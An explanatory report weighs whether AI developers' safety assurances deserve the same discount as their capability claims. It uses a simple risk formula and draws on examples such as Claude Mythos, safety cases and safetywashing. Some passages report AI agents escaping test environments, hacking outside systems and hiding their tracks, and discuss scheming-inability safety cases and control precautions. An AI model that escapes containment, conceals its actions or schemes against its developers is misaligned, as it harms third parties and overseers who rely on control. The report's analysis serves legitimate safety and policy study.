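# Applying the same hype discount to AI developers' capability claims and safety assurances

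## The case for doubting capability claims and safety assurances alike

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) make public claims about what their systems can do or soon will do, and give reasons to expect that the systems will not cause harm. Many sceptics read the capability claims as marketing. The safety assurances come from the same companies, with the same money at stake, and arguably deserve the same treatment. How dangerous AI looks to a sceptic may therefore depend on whether they doubt the safety assurances too.

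A developer can make a capability claim and a safety assurance in the same sentence. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic wrote that the "large increase in capabilities" of its new Claude Mythos Preview model had led it to decide against general release. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes the line in an article on why AI executives call their own products dangerous. A reader comes away thinking that the product is powerful and its maker is careful. OpenAI made a similar pair of statements in June 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. It predicted that by March 2028 AI systems would be able to design and train their own successors with little human involvement, and it argued that society can make AI safe with the right guardrails, as it did for cars with seatbelts and speed limits.

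### Terms

A *capability claim* is a developer's statement that its system can do something, or soon will, such as OpenAI's date of March 2028. A *safety assurance* is a developer's statement that harm from its system is unlikely. The developer may base this assurance on safeguards (measures such as filters, monitoring or refusal training that are meant to stop a capable system from causing harm), on the system's alignment (how closely it pursues what its developers and users intend), or on a policy the developer promises to follow. Many assurances appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model on its abilities, tests and safeguards. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that AI companies publish these voluntarily, whereas drug companies must make similar-looking disclosures.

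An *inability claim* is a statement that a system cannot do something dangerous, so it is a capability claim that serves as a safety assurance. Google DeepMind made one about scheming, in which a system covertly works against its developers. It presented the claim as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Outside reviewers judged the case by the rigour needed for a deployment decision. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they reported "important gaps and shortcomings", which they attributed more to the state of the field than to Google DeepMind. Inability claims commonly understate what a model can do because testers put too little effort into drawing out its full abilities, a process called elicitation. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* adds that outside tests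 sometimes suggest stronger capabilities than the companies' own tests do. The sceptic's rule of thumb that systems can do less than their makers say is therefore wrong for inability claims.

A *danger warning* is a developer's statement that its own system, or the technology, is dangerous. It works differently from the other kinds, and this report discusses it separately below.

A *hype discount* is the reduction in weight a reader gives a claim because the speaker profits if people believe it. How far the claim should move the reader can be calculated from the ratio between how likely the speaker is to make it if it is true and how likely if it is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a neutral inspector calls safeguards sound 90% of the time when they are sound and 10% of the time when they are not. A reader who began at even odds should then be 90% confident that the safeguards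 are sound. If a developer with a launch date calls them sound 95% of the time when they are and 80% of the time when they are not, the same reader should be only about 54% confident. The developer's statement is weak evidence that the safeguards are sound, but it is not evidence that they are unsound. Even a complete discount only returns readers to what they believed before they heard the claim, and they need other evidence to change that belief.

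### The argument in steps

No single author seems to have published a standard statement of the whole argument. The version below is assembled from essays, interviews and policy papers.

1. A developer profits when others believe that its systems are powerful.
2. That profit is a reason to discount its capability claims.
3. The developer also profits when others believe that its systems are safe.
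4. So the same reason applies to its safety assurances.
5. So a reader who discounts only the capability claims is inconsistent.

The reader in the last step applies a *one-sided discount*. The alternative, an *even discount*, applies the same standard of doubt to both kinds of claim, though it need not lower confidence in both by the same amount.

Few people dispute that AI developers profit from a reputation for building powerful models. Daily Sabah reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in early June 2026 that they had filed preliminary applications for a stock market listing, at a time when each was releasing new models every four to six weeks. Some sceptics conclude that a model release, including its technical documentation, is advertising aimed at customers and investors, though they accept that advertising can contain true statements.

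The writer Cal Newport draws the strongest practical conclusion, proposing in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that readers "almost entirely discount any claims made by the AI companies themselves" until someone can verify them independently. He was writing about Mythos's hacking ability and aimed the rule at capability claims. But "any claims" includes safety assurances, so anyone who adopts the rule as worded should also treat a promise of robust safeguards as unproven.

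The same rule should apply to the sceptics' own evidence. A commenter under Newport's article pointed out that two findings he had listed separately, both suggesting that small, cheap models could match Mythos, came from a single experiment. The testers had given the small models the faulty piece of code, often with hints. Defenders of the developers complain more broadly that sceptics examine evidence of progress harder than evidence of limits. That is a fair reason to check debunkings more carefully, but it is not a reason to take a company's word.

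A profit motive does not show that a claim is false. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that rushing ahead with AI is likely to kill everyone, accept that some cynicism about executives is warranted. But they argue in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the book's website, that the public can learn a little from a chief executive's incentives about how far to trust the executive, and not much about the machines. They were writing about warnings of danger, but the point applies equally to capability claims and safety assurances.

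### Whether the motive to seem safe is as strong

The third step carries most of the load. If developers gained little from looking safe, the one-sided discount would be reasonable.

There is decent evidence that AI developers gain from emphasizing safety. In September 2026, the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly called for a pause in development. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the two companies saw an opening to highlight their safety work and position themselves as cautious market leaders, just when they needed fresh capital before going public. An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the agency that "people want to know AI is being developed safely".

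Pressure also comes from inside the companies. A developer that has promised to test its models cannot sell a powerful one until someone at the company judges it fit for release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading developers, describes a "structural conflict of interest" in which companies that compete on capability and speed also decide when their own systems are too risky to release, and their safety teams can come under pressure to narrow a review or sign off early. On that account, a company that wants to sell a powerful model will also want to find it safe.

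David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in October 2026. The newsletter author Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes his complaint that the companies are not "being nearly careful enough". In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that the company's habit of trying out many models had worked for chatbots but fell far short of the rigour and redundancy needed for agents, which are systems that take actions in the world. He was well placed to judge how careful the company was, but he was not claiming that the reports he wrote were false.

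Other observations suggest that developers care less about looking safe than about looking powerful. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) describes the leading companies' message as one of getting on the train or getting left behind, which is an odd message if their priority is to reassure the public. Cigarette makers responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research, whereas AI companies, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, flood the debate with potential future risks. They would be unlikely to emphasize those risks if they wanted above all to seem harmless.

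Developers' statements about AI's risks vary with the speaker and the audience, however. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* notes that the typical head of a large technology company predicts a transformation that is overwhelmingly for the better, with risks that are not so bad. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Before Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, disinformation and several other concerns but, according to If Anyone Builds It, left that threat out. Yet the columnist Parmy Olson, in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, quotes him as saying that same year that "we face existential risk".

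Developers' motive to seem safe is real but less steady than their motive to seem capable, and it is probably strongest around a launch, when the question is whether a model is fit to release. That would justify a lighter discount on assurances if only motive mattered, but a speaker's willingness to make a false claim also depends on the chance of being caught. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a released model writes working code, but nobody can test a promise that a rare catastrophe will not happen, and a year without one is weak evidence for it. An assurance may therefore deserve the heavier discount even where the motive behind it is weaker.

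Capability claims about unreleased models are an exception, because they are as hard to check as safety assurances. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that developers work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on later ones months in advance. Developers can therefore base their predictions on evidence that outsiders lack, but outsiders can't tell whether those predictions are honest.

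Safety assurances have become somewhat easier to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites pre-release tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which the developers then addressed. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, one of which, Apollo Research, is to place a team of six inside the company for four months. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the strict sense, an *independent check* is evidence that the developer cannot edit, from a party it does not control. This arrangement comes close but falls short, and Zvi judges it weaker than the employee-level access Altman pledged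 in September.

The quality of the evidence also varies between developers, so discounting every assurance by the same percentage would be crude. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* calls xAI's assurances "dubious". The company said that its model refused almost all harmful requests even without filters, yet the model did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin. The article acknowledges that xAI may have intended this and that its safeguards may be narrow but effective.

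A sceptic who doubts capability claims but accepts safety assurances can answer the charge of inconsistency by pointing to a relevant difference, for instance that outsiders have tested a safeguard but not the claimed capability. Sceptics who think the systems are weak can also reply that they never relied on the assurances, because a system that cannot do much needs no safeguards. This reply works only if they have independent evidence that the systems are weak. If they are relying on a company's statement about what its system cannot do, they are still trusting the company.

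### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing*, a term modelled on "greenwashing", means presenting a product, company or research result as safer than it is, or as contributing more to safety than it does. A developer can do this without saying anything false, for example by concentrating on whichever safety problem suits it or publicising a safety team that has little power. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) uses the word for disclosure that satisfies formal metrics without improving safety. It recommends third-party audits, among other remedies, because developers have an incentive to disclose selectively.

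Ren and colleagues gave the word a narrower, measurable sense in *Safetywashing* (2024). They compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with the same models' general capabilities. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A developer can therefore raise its score on such a benchmark just by building a stronger model, then present the gain in capability as progress in safety.

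The consistency argument is strongest where one underlying improvement drives both the capability score and the safety score. A reader who dismisses the first as inflated then has no good reason to accept the second. The finding does not extend to every assurance, because many rest on something other than a benchmark and some safety scores do not rise with capability.

### Sceptics on both sides of the discount

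Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts both kinds of claim. According to the institute, she objects that Anthropic published no false positive rate for Mythos and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She adds that withholding the model supports the company's "safety first" image while keeping experts from validating the claims. The institute also reports that she dismisses Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon as "security theater". The promise depends on a classifier, a filter that detects forbidden requests. She argues that the filter has nothing to protect if the training data never contained nuclear secrets.

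She rejects the safeguard because she rejects the capability it is meant to contain. If the capability doesn't exist, a useless safeguard makes nobody less safe, so her second doubt does not raise her estimate of danger. Whether applying the same discount to both claims raises or lowers a person's estimate of risk therefore depends on how the claims are connected (the next section gives the formula).

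Gary Marcus, an academic and long-standing critic of AI hype, is alarmed for different reasons. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* he bets that the model is probably not as bad as Anthropic says, but he still calls for government oversight of releases and an international treaty. He considers these positions consistent because a system can do harm well short of general intelligence and the public is otherwise at the mercy of individual chief executives. He also discounts promised policies, and Daily Sabah quotes him calling both companies' talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing".

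Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, argues in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025) that the greatest risk from AI is misplaced faith in the robustness of "extremely brittle systems", which leads people to give them authority they should not have. In his view, believing a developer's claims is more dangerous when its system can do less. His doubts about capability make him more worried about deployment and less worried about superintelligence.

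Liron Shapira reverses the one-sided discount. He expects superintelligence but, in *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, calls the companies' safety efforts a "shockingly inadequate facade". He thinks their approach is convenient for them, but his case is mostly technical. He argues that studying how present models behave will not tell anyone how to make a far more capable system do what people want. It can be consistent to trust one kind of claim more than the other if the evidence for it is stronger, but readers who reject his technical premise have no reason to share his verdict.

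### The dispute over danger warnings

When a developer warns that its system is dangerous, readers think the system is more powerful, as they do after a capability claim, but also less safe. A developer that wants to seem both powerful and safe has reasons to issue the warning and to withhold it, so its motive is harder to judge than when it boasts or reassures. If the same company also offers a remedy, as in Anthropic's sentence about Mythos, the warning can help it seem both powerful and safe.

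Critics who call the warnings marketing suspect different schemes, which the blog post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) sorts into three. In the hype version, the warnings promote the product, since an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work. Serazio (2026) makes this charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, and Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* adds that boosters and doomers alike "proclaim the technology's awesome power". In the distraction version, talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who sees the warnings as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", and critics in the same report contrast them with the harm the companies are already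 doing. In the regulatory version, the warnings frighten governments into writing rules that only large firms can meet. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of this, and Daily Sabah reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued along similar lines.

The evidence for these charges is uneven. Olson cites studies going back to the 1940s which show that admitting weaknesses makes an argument more persuasive, especially to sceptical audiences. That explains how a warning could help sell a product, but not whether anyone issued one for that purpose. She also recalls that OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019 as too dangerous and later released it without incident, which shows that the warning was excessive but not whether it was sincere. Quanta Magazine offers more concrete evidence. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-4 included a much-repeated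 story about the model's behaviour but left out the human prompts and interventions, which made the model look more capable and more frightening than it had been. Still, the supposed strategy would be an odd one. Newport, who has no patience with the warnings, compares them in *Dear AI Companies* to Ford announcing that its own pickup trucks might burst into flames. He means to show that the companies are behaving absurdly, but the comparison also shows how rarely businesses sell things this way.

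Alexander's reply has three parts. The first is that experts without company ties are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. He also names people who gave up money to speak, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause even though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. The survey figure does not compare researchers with and without company ties, so it is better evidence that experts are worried than that those without ties are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton, one of his unaffiliated experts, also worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to give his warnings. Alexander's main point still holds, because many people with nothing to sell share the fear.

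Alexander's second point is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry, and in 2017 he said publicly that he feared an arms race. This is good evidence that Amodei did not invent the fear to promote a product. It is weaker evidence about why a company publishes a particular warning in a particular month ahead of a stock market listing. Alexander's third point is that the plots would be very stupid, which is a strong argument at least against the hype version. If governments came to believe that AI was likely to kill everyone, they would have reason to shut the industry down.

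People can also be sincere while exaggerating what they sell. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product. But he believes they are scared of what they are building and want something to step in and defuse the race.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the quarrel over sincerity is beside the point, because a danger is equally real whether or not anyone profits from mentioning it. They ask readers to look at the arguments about the technology, and point out that researchers with no corporate incentive were warning against it years before these companies existed. They also find it "very strange" to conclude that AI poses no severe threat from the premise that the heads of the companies are liars, when the companies "routinely downplay this issue". That remark is the nearest thing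 in print to the full argument for an even discount, since it implies that a cynic should doubt the companies' reassurances too.

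## How discounting both kinds of claim changes a risk estimate

Sceptics who doubt both kinds of claim can end up more worried or less. Which way they move depends on how a system's abilities and its safeguards combine to produce harm. On the simplest account, harm needs a system able to cause it and safeguards that fail to stop it:

R = c × f

Here R is the risk of one particular harm, such as a major cyberattack, over a fixed period. The term c is the probability that the system can cause that harm, and f is the probability that the safeguards fail to stop it if the system can cause it, so the safeguards' effectiveness is 1 − f. The formula leaves out how severe the harm would be and assumes that someone will attempt it or that the system will act on its own.

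A capability claim usually raises a risk estimate, and a safety assurance usually lowers it. Discounting the capability claim therefore makes the system look safer, while discounting the safety assurance makes it look more dangerous. If a reader discounts both equally, the net change in the estimate depends on which effect is larger.

### Three readers compared

Suppose a believer takes both claims at face value and estimates the risk as c × f. Discounting the capability claim changes c to c′, which is no higher than c, and discounting the safety assurance changes f to f′, which is no lower than f. A one-sided discounter, who doubts only the capability claim, gets c′ × f, and an even discounter gets c′ × f′.

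Whatever the size of the discounts, an even discounter's risk estimate is never lower than that of a one-sided discounter with the same c′, because f′ is at least as large as f. The two estimates differ by c′ × (f′ − f), which approaches zero as c′ does. In Khlaaf's view of Anthropic's nuclear filter, c′ is close to zero.

An even discounter may estimate a higher or lower risk than the believer does. The estimate is higher only if f′/f is greater than c/c′, meaning that doubt multiplies the chance of safeguard failure by more than it divides the chance that the system is capable. Since f′ cannot exceed 1, the new estimate cannot exceed c′. If c′ is below the believer's R, it must therefore be lower than R, even if the discounter assumes the safeguards are worthless.

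The figures below illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real system.

| Reader | c | f | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes both claims | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Doubts only the capability claim | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Doubts both claims | 0.4 | 0.505 | 0.202 |
| Never trusted the safeguards, before any discount | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| The same distrustful reader, after discounting both claims | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

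The believer accepts that the system is probably capable and that its safeguards are 99% effective. The one-sided discounter halves only c, which halves the risk. The even discounter also halves the claimed effectiveness, from 0.99 to 0.495, which raises f′ to 0.505. The resulting risk is about 25 times the believer's figure and 50 times the one-sided discounter's. The test also shows that the risk rises, because f has grown by a factor of 50.5 while c has shrunk by a factor of 2.

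The distrustful reader in the last two rows already thought the safeguards had an even chance of failing. Further doubt raises f only from 0.5 to 0.6, a factor of 1.2, while c falls by a factor of 4, so the risk drops from 0.40 to 0.12. The risk could not have risen, because even if the safeguards were certain to fail, it would equal c′, which is 0.2.

A reader might prefer a mechanical rule that takes the same percentage off c and off the claimed effectiveness. The risk estimate then rises only if the effectiveness left after the cut is greater than the original f. An equal cut therefore always lowers the estimate for a reader who initially thought that safeguards fail at least half the time. If the reader initially trusted a 99% assurance, almost any cut raises it.

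### Why near-certain assurances are so sensitive to doubt

If the believer halves c but also raises f from 0.01 to 0.02, the two changes cancel out. Doubling f this way only requires lowering the safeguard's estimated effectiveness by one percentage point, from 99% to 98%. When a safeguard is claimed to almost never fail, its stated chance of failure is so small that a slight doubt can multiply it several times. For a safeguard that fails half the time, the same one-point loss raises f from 0.50 to 0.51, which barely changes the risk estimate.

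Halving the safeguard's claimed effectiveness of 99% gives an f of 0.505. A reader would get the same f by giving a 50% chance that the developer is right about the 99% and a 50% chance that the safeguard does nothing. On that reading, the 0.202 in the table mostly reflects uncertainty about whether the safeguard works, rather than a judgement that it works half as well as claimed. If a good independent check confirmed the safeguard, the even discounter's risk estimate would drop to 0.004, and if the check showed that the safeguard was useless, the estimate would rise to 0.4. Astronomers were in a similar position in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question.

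Much smaller doubts also have a large effect. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) separate the strength of a safety claim from the confidence it deserves. In their example, a forecaster predicts sun all day, but such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, so the forecast deserves 95% confidence however firmly the forecaster states it. They treat a person's belief that a system is safe as depending on both strength and confidence, but leave open exactly how.

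A weighted average is one simple way to combine them. Suppose a reader is 95% confident in the argument for a 99% effective safeguard, and expects the safeguard to fail half the time if the argument is wrong. Then f is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.0345. Nearly three quarters of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Discounting the capability claim by half, to c = 0.4, still leaves a risk of about 0.014, well above the believer's 0.008, because the 5% doubt about the argument more than triples f.

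High confidence in a safety claim is also hard to reach. Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. Because the confidence levels multiply, 95% confidence in each component would give only about 70% confidence in the overall claim. This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that no separate argument supports the claim if a component fails. Barrett and colleagues accept that several different arguments for the same claim might justify more confidence.

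A developer can claim that its system poses no cyber risk, or only that the probability of damage above a stated amount is below a stated percentage. The second claim is easier to support, so it may deserve a smaller discount and leave a careful reader more reassured.

The chance that a safeguard fails at least once grows with the number of attempts. If it stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one in a hundred gets through is about 63%. The f in the formula has to cover the whole period, so a reader cannot copy it from a refusal rate in a system card. The forum post *AI demands unprecedented reliability* similarly argues that a technique that mostly works will fail somewhere, because a technology in wide use eventually meets every situation. It calls for AI to be more reliable than any past technology. One commenter objects that search engines are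 very unreliable and still useful, and that human drivers crash only about once in 100,000 miles, which shows that extreme reliability is possible where people work for it. The demand for unprecedented reliability makes most sense for harms that nobody could recover from.

### What a discount does to the evidence

A likelihood ratio, as used in the earlier example of the neutral inspector, is a less crude way to express distrust than cutting a claimed figure in half. It is the probability that a speaker would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. The reader multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, and a discount moves the ratio towards 1.

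The believer's figures in the table's first example follow from updating a reader's initial estimates. Suppose that before hearing from the company, the reader put c at 0.25 and gave the safeguards an even chance of holding. A believer thinks the company is 12 times more likely to make the capability claim if it is true than if it is false, so odds of 1 to 3 become 4 to 1 and c rises to 0.8. The believer uses a ratio of 99 for the assurance, so the odds that the safeguards hold go from even to 99 to 1 and f falls to 0.01.

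If the reader discounts both statements to a ratio of 2, the odds on capability become 2 to 3, so c′ is 0.4, and the odds that the safeguards hold become 2 to 1, so f′ is about 0.33. The risk is then about 0.13. If the reader gives both statements no weight, c and f return to 0.25 and 0.5, and the risk is 0.125. The halving in the table put f′ at 0.505, slightly above the reader's starting point of 0.5. That treats the assurance as weak evidence against the safeguards, which makes sense only if developers are more likely to give such assurances when their safeguards are bad.

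With a complete discount, the reader's estimate is the prior for c times the prior for f, so two people who distrust a company equally can move in opposite directions if their priors differ. If the reader had started with c at 0.01 because they thought the harm was far beyond present systems, the complete discount would have given a risk of 0.005, below the believer's 0.008. If they had kept c at 0.25 but started with more faith in safeguards, say a 90% chance that they hold, the risk would have been 0.025, about three times the believer's figure.

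Priors also need support. A forecaster's record shows how often they have been wrong, and engineering standards for cars and aircraft specify how much testing a given level of risk requires. As of February 2025, Barrett and colleagues had found no such standard for advanced AI. Sceptics who fall back on a prior are often relying on a guess, and they should say so.

The likelihood ratio can also differ between parts of the same announcement. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Google disclosed in its post that the prompt had grown to thousands of lines, and it had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, called the post effectively a press release. But they warned against dismissing all such demonstrations,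 because this one added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. The narrower claim about long working periods therefore deserved more weight than the single-prompt claim, which deserved almost none.

### If weaker systems are easier to contain

The formula lets a reader change c without changing f, but in practice the two may be linked. A filter that a brilliant hacker could get past may be enough to stop a mediocre one. A sceptic who thinks a system is weaker than its maker says can reasonably argue that, even if it is capable of the harm, it will be only just capable and so easier to stop. In that case f′ should rise less than someone who discounts both claims equally would assume.

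In the first example, this narrows the gap, but the sceptic's risk estimate is still higher. If c′ is 0.4 and the sceptic puts f′ at only 0.1, the risk is 0.04, five times the believer's 0.008. For the estimates to match, f′ would have to be 0.02, which means the weaker system would have to be so easy to contain that the developer's near-perfect assurance was nearly right.

Safeguards also fail for reasons that have little to do with the strength of the system. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all disclosed hacking incidents during tests overseen by the Israeli company Irregular. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said that his staff had not set up the isolation guards as intended, that the models had not subverted them, and that the company fixed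 the problem the same day. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, similarly attributes recent testing failures to faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented.

If that is right, f was high because people made ordinary mistakes, and a lower estimate of the models' ability would not have reduced f. Lahav's account needs a discount too, because he has published few technical details and his explanation is convenient for the developers whose models his firm tests. His account also doesn't support a c near zero, since some of the models that got out then hacked into outside websites and computer systems.

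Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that many cybersecurity practitioners similarly see no new milestone in AI's hacking ability in this year's incidents and blame companies for neglecting basic precautions. This view discounts both kinds of claim equally, which lowers c and raises f. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, but they think c and f will move together more closely in future. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the best-known break-in, but that controlling more capable agents will require enough investment in new methods. If they are right, a reader who expects rapid progress has reason to worry about f as well as c.

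### When the assurance is about ability

The discussion so far has assumed that scepticism about ability lowers c, but scepticism about a claim of inability raises it. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of safety argument. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause harm, that it is able to but controls prevent it, or that it is able to but can be trusted not to. Arguments from control and trust concern f, while an argument from inability concerns only c.

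The cyberattack case they examined has this form. The overall claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It rests on the claims that the system would not help attackers mount conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Suppose a reader accepts this and puts c at 0.02. With no safeguards, f is 1 and the risk is 0.02. If the reader then learns that the testers made little effort to draw out the system's abilities, a common weakness in such tests, c might rise to 0.3, and the risk would also rise to 0.3, with no offsetting discount to lower it.

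A sceptic therefore has to estimate c separately for each harm. A company may overstate how well its model writes software and understate how well it breaks into networks, even though the two skills overlap. The sceptic should correct each statement for the speaker's interest, which means raising c when a company says its model can't do something harmful.

### Harm from systems that work badly

The formula covers only harms that require a capable system. Other harms happen because a system is not good enough for the job people give it. *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay behind Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, describes a tool from the health software company Epic meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool appeared highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with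 false alerts. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in the test data often meant that the doctor had already spotted the sepsis.

When a developer says that a diagnostic tool is accurate, the same statement is both a capability claim and an assurance that patients will be safe if doctors rely on the tool. A reader who doubts the tool's accuracy therefore also doubts its safety, and their estimate of the risk can only go up.

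Khlaaf has made this case at length for military and other safety-critical uses. With Sarah Myers West, also of the AI Now Institute, she argued in April 2025 that AI's "persistent lack of performance" could lead to deadly strategic and tactical mistakes once armed forces build it into critical systems. Their paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that developers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering, including "safety cases" and "red-teaming", but badly weakened the methods behind it, and that the resulting assurances can't be verified.

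Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the analysis of technological risk, recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought matched the risks of everyday life. He thought that experts should measure a risk and that a democratic society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers now both measure the risk and decide how much is acceptable. Their argument applies to the formula too, because somebody must decide how much risk is too much before anyone can use a value for R to decide whether to deploy a system.

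To count these harms, a reader can add a second term to the formula: the probability that people rely on a system for a critical task, times the probability that it then fails harmfully. Suppose, again for illustration, that people rely on it with probability 0.3. If a sceptic raises the chance of harmful failure from 0.05 to 0.2, the second term rises from 0.015 to 0.06. Deaths in a hospital and a catastrophic cyberattack differ in scale, so the two terms need to be weighted for severity before they are added. But a sceptic who thinks AI is weak can't conclude that it is harmless while others rely on it. Hype raises this risk by persuading more people to do so, which is why Salvaggio's low opinion of the technology made him more worried about its deployment.

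### Relying on ordinary institutions instead

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still object that company promises were never the reason for feeling safe. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute makes this argument most fully. It treats AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity, whose effects depend on how slowly people and organisations adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in developers' safeguards against misuse. They write that training a model to refuse harmful requests has proved "extremely brittle", and they think this weakness is inherent. A model that drafts a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to the targets of a fraud. The main defences against misuse must therefore lie outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and operating systems, and trained staff.

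Their position adds a third factor, g, the probability that these outside defences fail, so that R = c × f × g. Someone who gives the developer's safeguards no credit sets f at 1. If c is 0.4 and g is 0.02, the risk is 0.008, the same as the believer's estimate in the first example. General distrust of AI companies lowers this person's risk estimate, because doubting the developer's capability claims lowers c, while doubting its assurances cannot raise f above 1.

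The result then depends entirely on g, and the case for a low g is strongest for accidents in regulated work. The essay describes a survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, largely because complex systems are hard to test for every condition they may encounter. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to try systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones, which would expose many failures early.

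Slow adoption offers no such protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for a hospital or a bank to reorganise its work. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, acknowledges this. For misuse, it relies on the balance between attack and defence, and on what it calls resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Its precedent is cybersecurity, where tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years and defenders have made good use of them. But the essay concedes that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended and that governments have done little about it. A low g for such targets therefore depends partly on the hope that future policy will improve their defences.

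The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, where Khlaaf and Myers West expect some of the worst failures. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the essay's premises that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the risk by controlling systems without also aligning them. If advanced AI spreads quickly, institutions will have less time to adapt, and g will be higher than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

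Kapoor and Narayanan's own revision in September 2026 is more telling, because they had the most invested in the argument. After a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests, they wrote that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They had also underestimated how quickly hacking ability could improve, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a system. Slow adoption doesn't help at that stage, because the system can do damage before any customer adopts it. Their earlier view had assumed that companies would behave sensibly in private, even though it seemed not to depend on company promises.

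They still hold the view. They expect dangers to become apparent gradually, which fits what happened here, since the agents hid their tracks badly and the public learned what the agents had done while the harm was still small. They now want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and they call for standards on how companies organise their control of agents. For harms that can begin inside a company, those proposals would give a sceptic something besides the company's word to rely on, but a low estimate of f today still depends on believing that the precautions are in place.

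## Self-driving cars: Cruise, Tesla and Waymo

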